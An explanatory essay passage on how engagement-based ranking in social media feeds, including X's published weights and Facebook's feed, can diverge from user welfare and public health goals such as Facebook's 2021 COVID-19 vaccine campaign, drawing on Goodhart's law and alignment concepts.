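# Engagement-Optimised Recommendation and Public Health Goals: Misalignment and the COVID-19 Vaccine Case

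## How a social media feed decides what to show

Engagement-optimised recommendation chooses and orders online content by how likely each person is to react to it. Most large social media platforms arrange their feeds mainly this way. A reaction, or engagement, can be a click, a like, a comment, a share or time spent watching. None of these measures whether a post is accurate or whether reading it improves anyone's health, so a feed built to collect reactions can work against the platform's other goals. Facebook ran into this problem in 2021, when it tried to promote COVID-19 vaccination to its users.

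Software called a recommender system chooses what a social media feed shows. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, contrast it with a search engine, which needs a query, whereas a recommender can offer items nobody asked for. This is useful for news, for example, because people cannot search for an event they have not heard of. Feeds also need to be ordered because there are so many posts. According to Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, most people on Facebook have more posts waiting than they could browse in one session.

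The simplest ordering puts the newest post first. Many platforms began with that or some other rule and later switched to ranking posts by predicted engagement. Instagram and Twitter (now X) switched in 2016 and Reddit in 2021, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). The paper grew out of a day-long workshop with staff from seven large platforms and is the fullest public account of what the industry has learned from its own experiments.

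### From thousands of posts to one screen

A large platform may hold billions of items, too many to run through an elaborate model each time somebody opens the app. It therefore selects posts in stages, using more computation per post as the number of posts shrinks. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence. The platform first removes items that break its rules. A fast, simple process then picks out candidates, which are posts the user might want to see. A more complex model scores each candidate, and the platform sorts the candidates by score. Finally, the platform re-ranks them for secondary reasons, such as avoiding a run of posts from one source.

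In the year of the vaccine campaign, Facebook's feed narrowed thousands of candidate posts to a few hundred, according to Meta's *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (2021). Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, last updated in June 2026, describes a similar process in the current version. The system gathers posts from a user's friends, groups and followed Pages, leaving out those flagged for rule violations. A lightweight model cuts these to about 500. Other models make predictions about each remaining post, and the system turns the predictions into a relevance score. It sorts the posts by that score, with some adjustment so that several videos do not appear in a row.

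Facebook makes separate predictions of how likely a user is to scroll past a post, open it full screen, look up who reacted to it, or click a link that leads off Facebook. It also predicts how long a user who clicks such a link will stay on the other site. Each prediction draws on signals, which are recorded facts about the user, the post and the setting. The signals Meta lists include the average time a user spends on each post and how often in the past week the user scrolled quickly past posts by the same friend.

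### The value function

A set of probabilities is not yet an ordering. To get one, the platform needs a value function, a formula that turns all the predictions about a post into a single number. In its usual form it is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + w₃ × P(action 3) + …

Here P is the estimated probability that this user will take the action on this post, and w is the weight, or number of points, that the platform gives the action.

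In the May 2026 release of its code, X listed fifteen predicted actions, from liking a post to reporting it, and combined them in this way. The working weights came out in August, and Antipov (2026) detailed them in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article for the Russian site SecurityLab. A like carried 0.5 points, a repost 1, a reply 5, and sharing the post by copying its link 20. Following a link to an outside website carried only 0.2. Some actions counted against a post. Pressing "not interested" carried −43.2 points, muting the author −58.8, and reporting the post −234.

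The weight for a report multiplies the probability that this viewer will report the post, which is on average more than a thousand times lower than the probability of a like. Without a very large weight, reports would hardly affect the score. X's engineers added this explanation the day after the release to correct some early readers of the code, who thought that one report cancels 468 likes.

Two invented posts illustrate the sum under X's August weights. A holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like from a given user, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.005% chance of a report. Its score on those three actions is 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.012, or about 0.088. A quarrelsome post has a 4% chance of a like from the same user, a 3% chance of a reply and a 0.02% chance of a report, so it scores 0.02 + 0.15 − 0.047, or about 0.123. The quarrelsome post ranks higher, although the user is less than half as likely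 to like it and four times as likely to report it.

A model can learn from data how probable a reply is, but the people running the platform decide whether a reply should count for ten likes. Facebook made such a decision in 2018, when it reweighted its News Feed around what it called "meaningful social interactions". Platforms often adjust their weights, as the Knight First Amendment Institute noted in an analysis of the code Twitter released in 2023, so any published list quickly goes out of date. Some platforms replace the fixed weighted sum with a neural network, but people still choose what it should value. Moehring and colleagues describe how the platform first writes rules that assign a value to each kind of past behaviour, and the network then learns to predict that value for new posts.

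Ranking formulas often add hundreds of terms and adjustments to the weighted sum, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Meta says Facebook ranks a post lower if it predicts that the content is objectionable under its guidelines. X multiplies the score of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75. It also applies a shrinking multiplier to repeated posts by one author, with a minimum of 0.25. Finally, it moves similar posts apart. Antipov observes that X accepts a slightly lower score in this step in exchange for variety.

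As the user scrolls, what they do or fail to do becomes training data for the next version of the models. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a platform cannot simply use this data to measure how engagement relates to quality, because it includes reactions only to posts that the ranking had already selected.

### What a platform can measure

The same paper sorts the available measurements into six kinds.

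| Measure | What it records | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | An action a user takes on an item | Click, like, comment, share, watch time |
| Retention | Whether users keep choosing to come back | Daily or monthly active users, number of sessions |
| Quality score | A rating of an item that does not depend on who is viewing it | Toxicity, spam, informativeness |
| Item-level survey | A user's answer to a question about one item | "Is this post worth your time?" |
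| User-level survey | A user's answer about the platform as a whole, or about the user's own attitudes | Satisfaction with the feed, general well-being |
| User control | A setting by which a user changes what appears later | Follow, block, mute, "see less like this" |

Engagement data is plentiful but skewed, since a small fraction of users often produces most of it. Survey responses are sparse, but the platform picks at random whom to ask. Cunningham and colleagues class a "like" as engagement rather than a control because other people can see it and it does not directly set what appears next. A value function can combine these different kinds of signal. X's formula, for example, includes predictions of blocks, mutes and reports, which are all controls by these definitions. A platform can also predict how a user would answer a survey question, using the same techniques that predict a click.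 Facebook and Instagram include such predictions, according to Meta's *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023).

Pure engagement ranking is therefore rare. In an interview for *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024), Jonathan Stray, a Berkeley researcher and co-author of the workshop paper, said it ended around 2014 or 2015. His co-author Ravi Iyer, who had spent four and a half years at Meta, added that engagement terms still dominate, as they always have. "Engagement ranking" is best understood as ordering a feed mainly by predicted engagement, with other terms included.

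That still describes the main feeds in 2026. Facebook picks suggested posts by predicting what a user is "most likely to be interested in or engage with", according to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, and X ranks posts by its weighted sum of predicted actions. Recent changes mostly affect which behaviour counts. In October, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported Musk's announcement that X is developing models to better predict how long users view posts and whether they finish reading them.

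### Four meanings of "optimise"

Companies pursue objectives at several levels, so a platform can optimise for engagement at one level but not at another. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four of these levels.

The broadest goal is the company's, a headline figure such as daily active users or revenue. Individual product teams have their own goals, usually over six to twelve months. A team measures its progress by comparing other users with a holdout, a random group who do not receive its new features. Staff decide whether to release each proposed change by running a launch test, an experiment of a week or two in which they look at clicks, impressions (the number of items displayed) and quality. At the lowest level, the value function runs whenever somebody opens the feed, and it contains only predictions about single items, such as the probability of a click.

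TikTok shows why the levels need separate names. Moehring and colleagues report that its key metrics are retention and time spent, while its ranking predicts likes, comments and watching. The claims that TikTok optimises for retention and that it optimises for likes are both correct, because they describe different levels.

The levels can also conflict. In 2012 YouTube changed its value function from maximising clicks to combining clicks with watch time. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long term. If YouTube had judged the launch test on clicks alone, it would have rejected the change. Moehring and colleagues think companies tend to favour short-term results because they reward product teams for quick gains in usage and investors reward large audiences.

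No one has a reliable way to work out the right weights from a company goal, so the engagement terms in a value function are, to a fair degree, educated guesses about what makes people return. Suppose a platform wants the weights that bring the most people back next year. Testing them properly would take many large, long experiments, so staff can try only a small part of the possible range. Past data on users is easier to obtain and gives more precise estimates, but people who comment a lot differ from people who don't in ways unrelated to the ranking, and it is hard to separate out those differences. Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus on best practice, though the workshop participants did have a rule of thumb that actions requiring more time, effort or intent, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, tend to be worth more for retention than quick ones.

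### Why platforms rank by engagement

Platforms rank posts by predicted engagement partly because it makes them money. An advertising business earns more when more people spend more time on the platform, and their activity also yields data for targeting advertisements, which Moehring and colleagues describe as a self-reinforcing cycle. The predictions also carry some information about what users want. When platforms remove engagement ranking for a random group of users, they spend less time there.

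In 2018 Facebook gave some users a feed closer to chronological order. After ten days their time on the site had fallen by 3%, and it was still falling when the experiment ended. Twitter ran a much longer test by keeping a holdout group on the chronological timeline when it introduced its ranked one in 2016. A 2022 paper by Bandy and Lazovich found that users in this group had about 38% fewer impressions per day. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 also found that chronological feeds reduced use. Several companies at the workshop said that they too kept long-term chronological groups, and that time spent and retention in these groups stayed substantially lower for months or years.

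These results are strong evidence that ranked feeds hold people's attention better, but weaker evidence about the effect of engagement predictions in particular. The comparison groups had the platform's complete ranking system, including its quality scores, so the tests cannot isolate the engagement terms. The "chronological" feeds also usually kept some quality filters and diversity rules. The public figures count minutes and impressions, while the finding that fewer people come back at all rests mostly on what company staff reported at the workshop. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the experiments measured only viewers. If everyone's feed changed at once, the people who write the posts might behave differently too, and no holdout of this design would detect that.

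The lost time can be a loss to users as well as to advertising revenue. In his interview with Hendrix, Stray argues that a person who returns to a product over months or years is probably getting something out of it, and that people generally spend more time on things that matter to them. He thinks ranking by engagement makes a better product in many cases. This seems right, though the argument is stronger for retention than for any single click, which may reflect curiosity or annoyance as easily as interest. It also covers only people who come back. Stray and colleagues count people who do not use a platform among those with a stake in how its recommender works, and those people generate no clicks for a value function to count.

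## What misalignment means, and whose goals the ranking can fail

Misalignment is a systematic gap between what a system optimises and a stated goal it is supposed to serve. A feed optimises its value function, but the goal has to come from somewhere else, such as a company announcement, a user's own account of what they want, or a public health target. A feed can therefore predict every click correctly and still serve its users badly, or harm people who never open it. Occasional bad guesses are not misalignment. A feed that now and then shows a gardener a post about motorbikes has made a prediction error, whereas one that reliably ranks quarrels above the gardening advice a user came for is misaligned with that user's goal.

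### Faults, misuse and conflicts of interest

A software fault makes a system depart from its own objective. If a coding error changed X's weight for a report from −234 to +234, reports would push posts up the feed, and correcting the sign would solve the problem. Misalignment remains even when the code works as its engineers intended. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, note that some definitions of alignment exclude faults for this reason. A system can crash even though its goal matches what its operator wanted.

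*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. The nearest equivalent on a feed is a group that coordinates comments and shares to push a false claim up the ranking. If the ranking would favour the same claim when ordinary users posted it in good faith, the feed is also misaligned. Misuse and misalignment often occur together because manipulators can exploit a ranking that rewards replies.

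The Google DeepMind paper uses "misalignment" only for an AI that knowingly goes against its developer's intent, and acknowledges that other writers use the word more broadly. A ranking formula cannot knowingly go against anyone's intent, so a feed falls outside the paper's definition. Writers on recommender systems generally use the broader sense, which does not require the system to have any intent.

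A conflict of interest arises when people or organisations want different things. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI agent that buys the more expensive of two identical products. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, harmless and honest, but the paper argues that these principles do not address conflicts between the company and its customer. Some authors count such conflicts as misalignment. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), for example, treats advancing the developer's interests at the user's expense as one dimension of the alignment problem. Conflicts of interest and misalignment are still worth distinguishing, because either can occur without the other. A company's ranking may promote outrage even though the company gains nothing from it, and a company may exploit its users through a ranking that works exactly as it told them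 it would.

### Four goals a feed can fail

Suppose a feed shows a woman a heated argument about vaccine side effects late at night, and she reads all 200 comments. The feed gave her what she wanted at that moment. On reflection, she may wish she had gone to sleep or read a doctor's answer instead. If the company says it wants to promote vaccination, the argument may also have worked against that aim. It could also harm public health, including the health of people who have never used the feed but could catch an infection from someone who does.

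The feed's records of clicks and reading time are mainly evidence of what a user wanted at that moment. Finding out what users endorse on reflection requires asking them. Evidence about the company's aims comes from its statements and decisions, and evidence about public health comes from vaccination and disease rates.

These goals can conflict. Stray and colleagues observe that entertaining content may satisfy a short-term need while informative content brings longer-term benefits, and that a society may value informed users for its own reasons. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) calls a system misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense, whether it favours the user over society or society over the user. A feed that ignored everything its users asked for in order to promote public health could therefore be misaligned too. People can still disagree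 about how much favouring is disproportionate.

### When engagement rises and welfare falls

Engagement can rise while users become worse off, even if the platform wants only to make them happy. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show this with a mathematical model in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They introduce it with the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host cannot tell from watching the guest eat whether the guest loves chips or is hoping the host will move the bowl.

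In the model, each user has an impulsive self, which reacts to the item on the screen, and a reflective self, which looks ahead. The authors treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. The user goes through a session one item at a time, and four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of spending the same time on something else.
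- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. The authors call this "moreishness".

A session has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, the user gains v − W per item, for an average of 1/(1−q) items. Once it has had enough, the impulsive self may carry on for an average of p/(1−p) more items. Each of these costs the user W, because the user gets nothing from it and could be doing something else. Adding the phases together gives:

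session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

welfare = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

If welfare would be negative, the reflective self does not open the app, so the session length is zero. The platform can observe session length but not welfare. The table applies the formulas to invented content, with W set to 1.

| Content | v | q | p | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
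| Holds real interest for longer | 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| More moreish | 3 | 0.5 | 2/3 | 4 | 2 |
| Padded out | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Much more moreish | 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |

Three of these changes double the session from two items to four. Welfare doubles when the content holds real interest for longer, but halves when it becomes more moreish or is padded out. A platform that measures only session length would count all three changes as equally successful.

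Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content differs from the content that is best for the user, it is either more moreish, or it holds the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. Such a series harms even a user who has no impulsive self.

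The last row of the table shows the longest session that moreishness alone can produce, and there the user gains nothing overall. If the platform raises p any further, the user quits and engagement drops from its peak to zero. The authors compare this to the way people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users. The model also weakens the argument that people who keep coming back must be benefiting, because a returning user need only expect to be no worse off for the visit.

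Engagement is a good guide to welfare when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. Some moreishness can even help if the more moreish items are also worth more to the user. A platform needs to find out whether its content fits either case. One suggested method is to survey users after their sessions and check whether satisfaction rises or falls with session length.

The model is theoretical, so it shows what can happen but not how often. It assumes that the mix of content stays the same and that users correctly judge what a visit is worth to them. It also counts only the user's own welfare, not the welfare of anyone the user might infect.

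### The work of steering a feed

Users can try to correct a feed by ignoring what they would rather not see. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) uses a related model to work out how much foresight this takes. A user's reflective self decides whether to engage with an item, and the impulsive self determines for how long. More tempting items hold everyone's attention longer, but some users get more out of less tempting ones. The algorithm maximises engagement and infers from each user's behaviour which kind of user they are. To change what it recommends, a user has to refuse tempting items and give up the smaller reward they would have brought.

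If enough other users prefer the tempting items, refusing is worthwhile only for someone who looks far enough ahead. Shirali measures this by the user's horizon, roughly the number of future recommendations that the user takes into account. It must be longer than:

reward of the better item ÷ (reward of the better item − reward of the tempting item)

The user must look more than 10 steps ahead if the rewards are 10 and 9, but only more than 2 if they are 10 and 5. Users therefore have to look furthest ahead when the tempting item is almost as good as the better one, although they also lose least per item by giving in. Users whose horizons are too short engage fully with the tempting items, and the algorithm in effect aligns them with its own objective.

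A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, makes steering easier because users can express a preference without refusing the tempting item every time. If tempting items hold attention twice as long and the click lowers the user's payoff by 0.5, the threshold in the first example falls from 10 steps to 6. The model assumes that users know exactly what each item is worth to them, so real users may find steering harder.

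Evidence from existing feeds supports this. *Compass* (2026) reports that people significantly underuse the available controls, which require them to express a general preference by repeating the same small action. The paper presents a tool that prompts users to reflect while they scroll, then converts their answers into simulated engagement by imitating the clicks of someone who already behaves as the user would like to.

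### Functional misalignment

Lerman (2026) extends the argument from single users to whole populations in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*. She defines functional misalignment as a structural mismatch between the observable behaviour that algorithms optimise and what people want, need or value. She calls it "functional, not intended" because the systems work as designed.

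Lerman proposes three mechanisms that work together. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements, so models trained on behaviour learn mostly from these reactions. Because the models keep learning from behaviour that the ranking has already shaped, small early differences grow. Across millions of users, these feedback loops produce effects that nobody chose, such as hostility between political groups.

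Lerman's clearest evidence for the feedback loop is MusicLab, a 2006 experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts. Participants rated unknown songs that the site ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs became dominant, different songs succeeded in identical settings, and a song's quality poorly predicted its popularity. This happened without any personalisation. The evidence for the wider social harms is weaker, and Lerman notes that researchers still debate whether social media causes mental health problems.

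If she is right, several popular remedies will achieve less than hoped. More data about impulsive behaviour does not reveal what people value, and better prediction may only speed up the pursuit of the wrong objective. Publishing the ranking formula does not change it. She concludes that adding terms to an engagement formula cannot protect some values, which need limits on optimisation itself. Her claim is stronger than that of Kleinberg and colleagues, who find that the harm depends on the content. Their result suggests testing a particular feed before concluding that its engagement terms are harmful.

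### Direct and social alignment

Korinek and Balwit ask whose goals a system should serve. A system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whatever it does to other people. It is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The difference comes from externalities, which are effects on people who have not agreed to them and receive no compensation.

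The authors give two versions of a story in which the software and its effects are the same but the designer's goals differ. In both, Mark builds a recommender to maximise engagement on a social network, and political polarisation rises. In the first version, this dismays him. He gave the system too narrow a goal, so direct alignment has failed. In the second, he learns about the polarisation and does not change course. The system has done what he wanted, but social alignment has failed.

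Direct alignment can break down at three steps. The operator has to work out what it wants, then convey this to the system, which has to turn the goal into the right actions. Social alignment adds the difficulty that people disagree. Korinek and Balwit therefore ask only that a system respect the choices on which society generally agrees, not that it avoid every externality. For example, a company that wins customers from a rival harms the rival, but society accepts competition.

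Comparing a ranking system's results with the company's stated goal tests direct alignment, while comparing them with public health goals tests social alignment. Users' wants count toward direct alignment only as far as the company adopts them as a goal. Otherwise they fall under social alignment, since users are among the people the system affects.

### Three hard cases

A user may think carefully and still want to see anti-vaccine posts. A feed that supplies them gives the user what they want, both in the moment and on reflection, but may fail public health. Better surveys and controls would then make the public health problem worse. Stray and colleagues similarly ask whether a platform may, or even must, go against the wishes of a user who wants to watch dieting videos but seems to have an eating disorder. In their case the harm falls mainly on the user, whereas an infectious disease also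 harms others, so the argument for intervening is stronger.

Much depends on what counts as reflection. A user who wants the posts because of a false belief about vaccines might lose interest after learning the truth. Korinek and Balwit list the preferences people would have if informed separately from those their behaviour reveals. Other users would still want the posts after learning the truth, and for them the conflict with public health would remain.

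Suppose a feed pleases every user but lowers vaccination. User surveys would show no problem, and if the company has no health goal, the feed is directly aligned too. It probably fails social alignment, since nearly everyone would prefer fewer deaths from an infectious disease. There is far less agreement on whether a platform may hold back posts that its users enjoy in order to raise vaccination. The case also assumes that vaccination is lower than it would have been under some other ranking, which a falling vaccination rate alone does not establish.

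Finally, a company might announce a health goal but never put it into the value function. If the ranking works against the goal, it is misaligned with it, even though the code runs as written. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, the company failed to convey its goal to the system. The omission alone does not prove misalignment, because the company might pursue the goal in other ways, such as banners or the removal of false posts. If the announcement was insincere, the feed does what the company wants and the announcement is misleading. Judging a feed by stated goals avoids having to guess what executives privately want, but a company could then escape criticism by stating no goals, which is a good reason to treat public health as a separate test.

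### Was the feed simply aligned with profit?

A 2025 discussion on LessWrong, *Social media feeds misaligned when viewed through AI safety*, asked whether such feeds are misaligned or only aligned with their owners' motives, such as profit. There is a good case for the second view. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes the algorithms as "good for advertisers first and users second", because advertising pays for the feeds. *Book excerpt: The problem is bad incentives* (2023), from a draft book on algorithms and misinformation, argues that teams optimise for the goals their company sets. Even a critical Brookings article, *@elonmusk and @twitter* (2022), said that Twitter's recommender seemed directly aligned while harming society. On this view, the algorithms work as intended and the fault lies in the companies' incentives.

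The vaccine case is harder to explain this way, because Facebook's leadership also wanted people to get vaccinated. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, launched a campaign to promote COVID-19 vaccines in March 2021. In *Why we need a new agency to regulate advanced artificial intelligence* (Brookings, 2021), Korinek therefore classes the campaign's troubles as a failure of direct control. He attributes most of the other problems in the Facebook Files, a Wall Street Journal series based on leaked documents, to a company that put engagement and profit ahead of the common good. The model by Kleinberg and colleagues supports a similar conclusion, since its platform aims only to benefit users and still goes wrong.

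Neither reply rules out a role for incentives. A company can sincerely hold a health goal and still refuse to give up any engagement for it. In that case, the feed would match the company's overall priorities while failing one of its stated aims. The best evidence is what Facebook did when a change would have helped the campaign but reduced engagement.

The remedy depends on the cause of the misalignment. If direct alignment failed, the company has its own reasons to improve its measurements and its value function. Korinek still wants a federal agency to direct resources to research on the problem, because companies have too little incentive to invest in work that benefits everyone. If inconsistent preferences are the cause, platforms need to ask users what they value and give them easier ways to say so. If social alignment failed, pressure has to come from outside the company. Korinek and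 Balwit suggest impact assessments like those for highways and airports, along with social norms, legal mandates and taxes. They prefer taxes to bans where some of a harmful activity is worth keeping.

If advertising is the root of the problem, more competition might help. An article on the economics site ProMarket argues that ad-funded platforms would design their products more around what consumers want if consumers had good alternatives. This would mainly serve users' goals. Platforms competing for people who enjoy anti-vaccine posts would have a reason to show them more of those posts.

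## Why engagement and value come apart

A platform that ranks by engagement uses it as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure. Proxies tend to become less reliable once people optimise them, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

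### Four ways a proxy fails

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a proxy can fail to serve the underlying goal, and all four can affect a feed. The most basic, called regressional, affects any imperfect proxy because the proxy includes noise. The posts with the most likes tend to be both better and luckier than others, so their quality is usually lower than you would expect from their likes. Picking posts by likes may still be better than picking at random.

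Extremal failure occurs when a relationship that holds for ordinary values breaks down at extreme ones. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds faster than it was built for. On a feed, five comments under a post may mean that friends found it interesting, while 5,000 may mean that strangers are arguing.

In causal failure, acting on the proxy breaks its link with the goal. A teacher who alters test scores can raise them without teaching anyone anything, and a platform that makes its like button bigger may collect more likes for the same posts. Adversarial failure involves other people with their own goals. Once page owners know that comments raise a post's rank, they can write posts to provoke comments.

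### Picking the top 1%

If a feed ranks 2,000 posts by engagement and a user reads the first 20, they see only the top 1%. The quality of those posts depends on r, the correlation between engagement and quality across all 2,000.

Suppose engagement and quality are jointly normal, meaning that they follow a bell curve extended to two quantities, and measure both in standard deviations from the average. A post with engagement e then has an expected quality of r × e. The top 1% of posts by engagement are those more than 2.33 standard deviations above average, and their mean engagement is about 2.67. Therefore:

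average quality of the top 1% = 2.67 × r

A correlation of −0.2 is weak. It accounts for only 4% of the variation in quality, and most people would struggle to see it on a scatter plot. Yet when r is −0.2, the selected posts have an average quality of −0.53, and a post of that quality is worse than about 70% of the posts the feed could have shown. The table gives this average for other values of r and for looser and stricter selection.

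| r | Top 10% | Top 1% | Top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.33 | 1.68 |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.2 | −0.35 | −0.53 | −0.67 |

Stricter selection raises the average quality of the selected posts when r is positive and lowers it when r is negative. A platform with a negative r therefore serves worse posts as its stock of candidates grows. The top row also shows the regressional effect. Ranking directly by quality would give a top 1% averaging 2.67, so a proxy with a correlation of 0.5 achieves half that average.

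In this calculation, optimising a proxy with a positive r can bring less benefit than hoped but never does harm. That result depends on the normal distribution, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They treat a proxy as the true goal plus a discrepancy, and ask whether proxy and goal still correlate among the highest-scoring items. If the discrepancy is normal, the correlation falls towards zero extremely slowly. If its tail is somewhat thicker, the correlation can reach zero, and further optimisation then neither helps nor harms. If the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, a few items score far above their merit. The correlation at the top can then turn negative, in which case further optimisation makes things worse.

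For the thick-tailed case, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that a proxy with an overall correlation of 0.9 with the goal should not be used to select anything narrower than the top 49%, and that selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. How far this applies to a feed is debatable, because a post's total shares can run to millions, but the predicted probability that one user will share it cannot exceed 1. The result therefore fits the spread of viral posts across a platform better than the ordering of one person's feed.

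### When the correlation depends on the topic

Engagement can be a good proxy for most posts and a bad one for health and politics. Suppose 90% of posts are about everyday life, with a correlation of 0.3 between engagement and quality, and 10% are about health or politics, with a correlation of −0.4. If both groups have the same average and spread on both measures, the correlation over all posts is:

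0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × (−0.4) = 0.23

The top 1% of all posts then average 0.61 in quality, but the health and politics posts among them average −1.07. An analyst who looks only at the overall average would conclude that engagement ranking works. The problem would be larger if health and politics posts also drew more engagement on average. If their mean engagement were half a standard deviation higher, they would fill about 28% of the top 1% instead of 10%.

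These numbers are invented, but platform staff described something similar at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues wrote up. Many had found negative correlations between quality scores and engagement, and some said these were stronger for political and health content. The paper also cites a BuzzFeed analysis in which half of the most-engaged-with Facebook posts about the 2016 US election were misinformation, far above the usual rate. A plausible reason is that people like a holiday photo because it is nice, but may comment on a vaccine post because it is alarming or wrong. A public health campaign could therefore do badly even on a platform where engagement ranking improves the average post.

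### Quick reactions and considered judgements

Engagement and value can be negatively correlated because platforms record clicks and scrolling automatically but have to ask users for their considered opinions. In Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), Ziv Epstein, who led a recent study of X, says platforms rely on engagement because it is "easy to measure".

Quick reactions are also easier to predict. Lerman argues that they vary less from person to person than reflective judgements, and that people with too much to read fall back on mental shortcuts, which makes their reactions even more predictable. She adds that bad news gets more attention than good news because ignoring a threat can be catastrophic. Reflective judgements are harder to predict. One platform at the workshop reported that its predictions of survey answers typically correlated at only about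 0.2 with the answers users gave.

People seem to want different things when they stop to think. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, a 2023 experiment, compared a recommender based on what participants actually wanted to read with one based on what they ideally wanted to read. Participants were more likely to choose the articles that matched their actual preferences, and enjoyed them more. But they felt their time was better spent with the ideal recommendations, and were more willing to pay for that service and use it again. A platform that counted clicks would have chosen the recommender that users valued less. Young adults interviewed for *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) also distinguished between what tends to draw engagement and what an ideal feed would put first.

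Some experiments find that people avoid bad content. In *The clickbait paradox*, Vijaykumar (2026) had 203 adults rate mock social media posts that were either true or false and written in either a clickbait or a plain style. Participants said they were less likely to engage with the clickbait posts. They also said they were less likely to like or comment on false posts than true ones, but just as likely to share them.

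This result is a reason not to assume that false posts always get more engagement. It is weaker evidence about behaviour on real feeds, because participants reported what they would do while also judging whether each post was true. Their answers are closer to considered judgements than to the quick reactions a platform records. An average over 203 people is also weak evidence about the small minority of users who often produce most of the engagement. The result for sharing matters most here, because shares spread false posts to new readers.

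### Feedback from the ranking

The ranking also changes the behaviour it learns from. Suppose a model slightly overestimates how much a user likes political arguments. It shows more of them, the user replies to some, and the replies enter the training data as evidence that the estimate was right. The user has had fewer chances to react to anything else, so the data contains little that could correct the mistake.

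El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a simple version in which recommendations gradually alter a user's preferences, and even there, optimising the measure eventually harmed the goal. They conclude that testing an algorithm on fixed past data is far from enough, because the data cannot show how people will change once the algorithm is running. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, in *Ranking for engagement* (2026), also studied the loop between users' behaviour and a post's visibility, using an economic model. In their model, giving more weight to likes and reshares amplifies misinformation.

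Both results are theoretical. They show that a loop can do harm under stated assumptions, but not how strong the loop is on any real platform.

### What people learn to post

People who write posts also respond to the ranking. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, describes engagement ranking as a "selection environment". The ranking rewards some messages, writers learn which ones spread, and over time the messages available to everyone change. Some European political parties, for example, told Facebook that they had changed their posts after it reweighted its ranking in 2018.

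Clementson uses this argument to explain why experiments on feeds seem to disagree. Changing people's Facebook and Instagram feeds during the 2020 US election had no measurable effect on several political attitudes over three months. But Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that X's algorithm shifted some opinions. Both experiments measured only the people reading the feeds, so neither could detect a change in what everybody writes. The platforms' own holdouts have the same limitation.

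His article is a commentary and does not measure the behaviour he describes, but there are clear cases of it. In 2019 Facebook found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the administrators' main tactic was to repost copied content that had already drawn high engagement. In this clear example of adversarial failure, the administrators needed to know what had worked before but did not need any interest in the communities they addressed.

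Ranking's effect on the total supply of posts is much harder to estimate, because researchers would need to know what people would have posted if the platform had never ranked by engagement. Comparing ranked and chronological feeds cannot show this, since the chronological feed also contains posts written to succeed in the ranked one.

### What Facebook found inside the company

Facebook's own staff found signs that high engagement went with low quality. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more, on average, with content as it gets closer to the limit of what the platform allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". The company therefore knew, three years before the vaccine campaign, that its behavioural data conflicted with its survey data.

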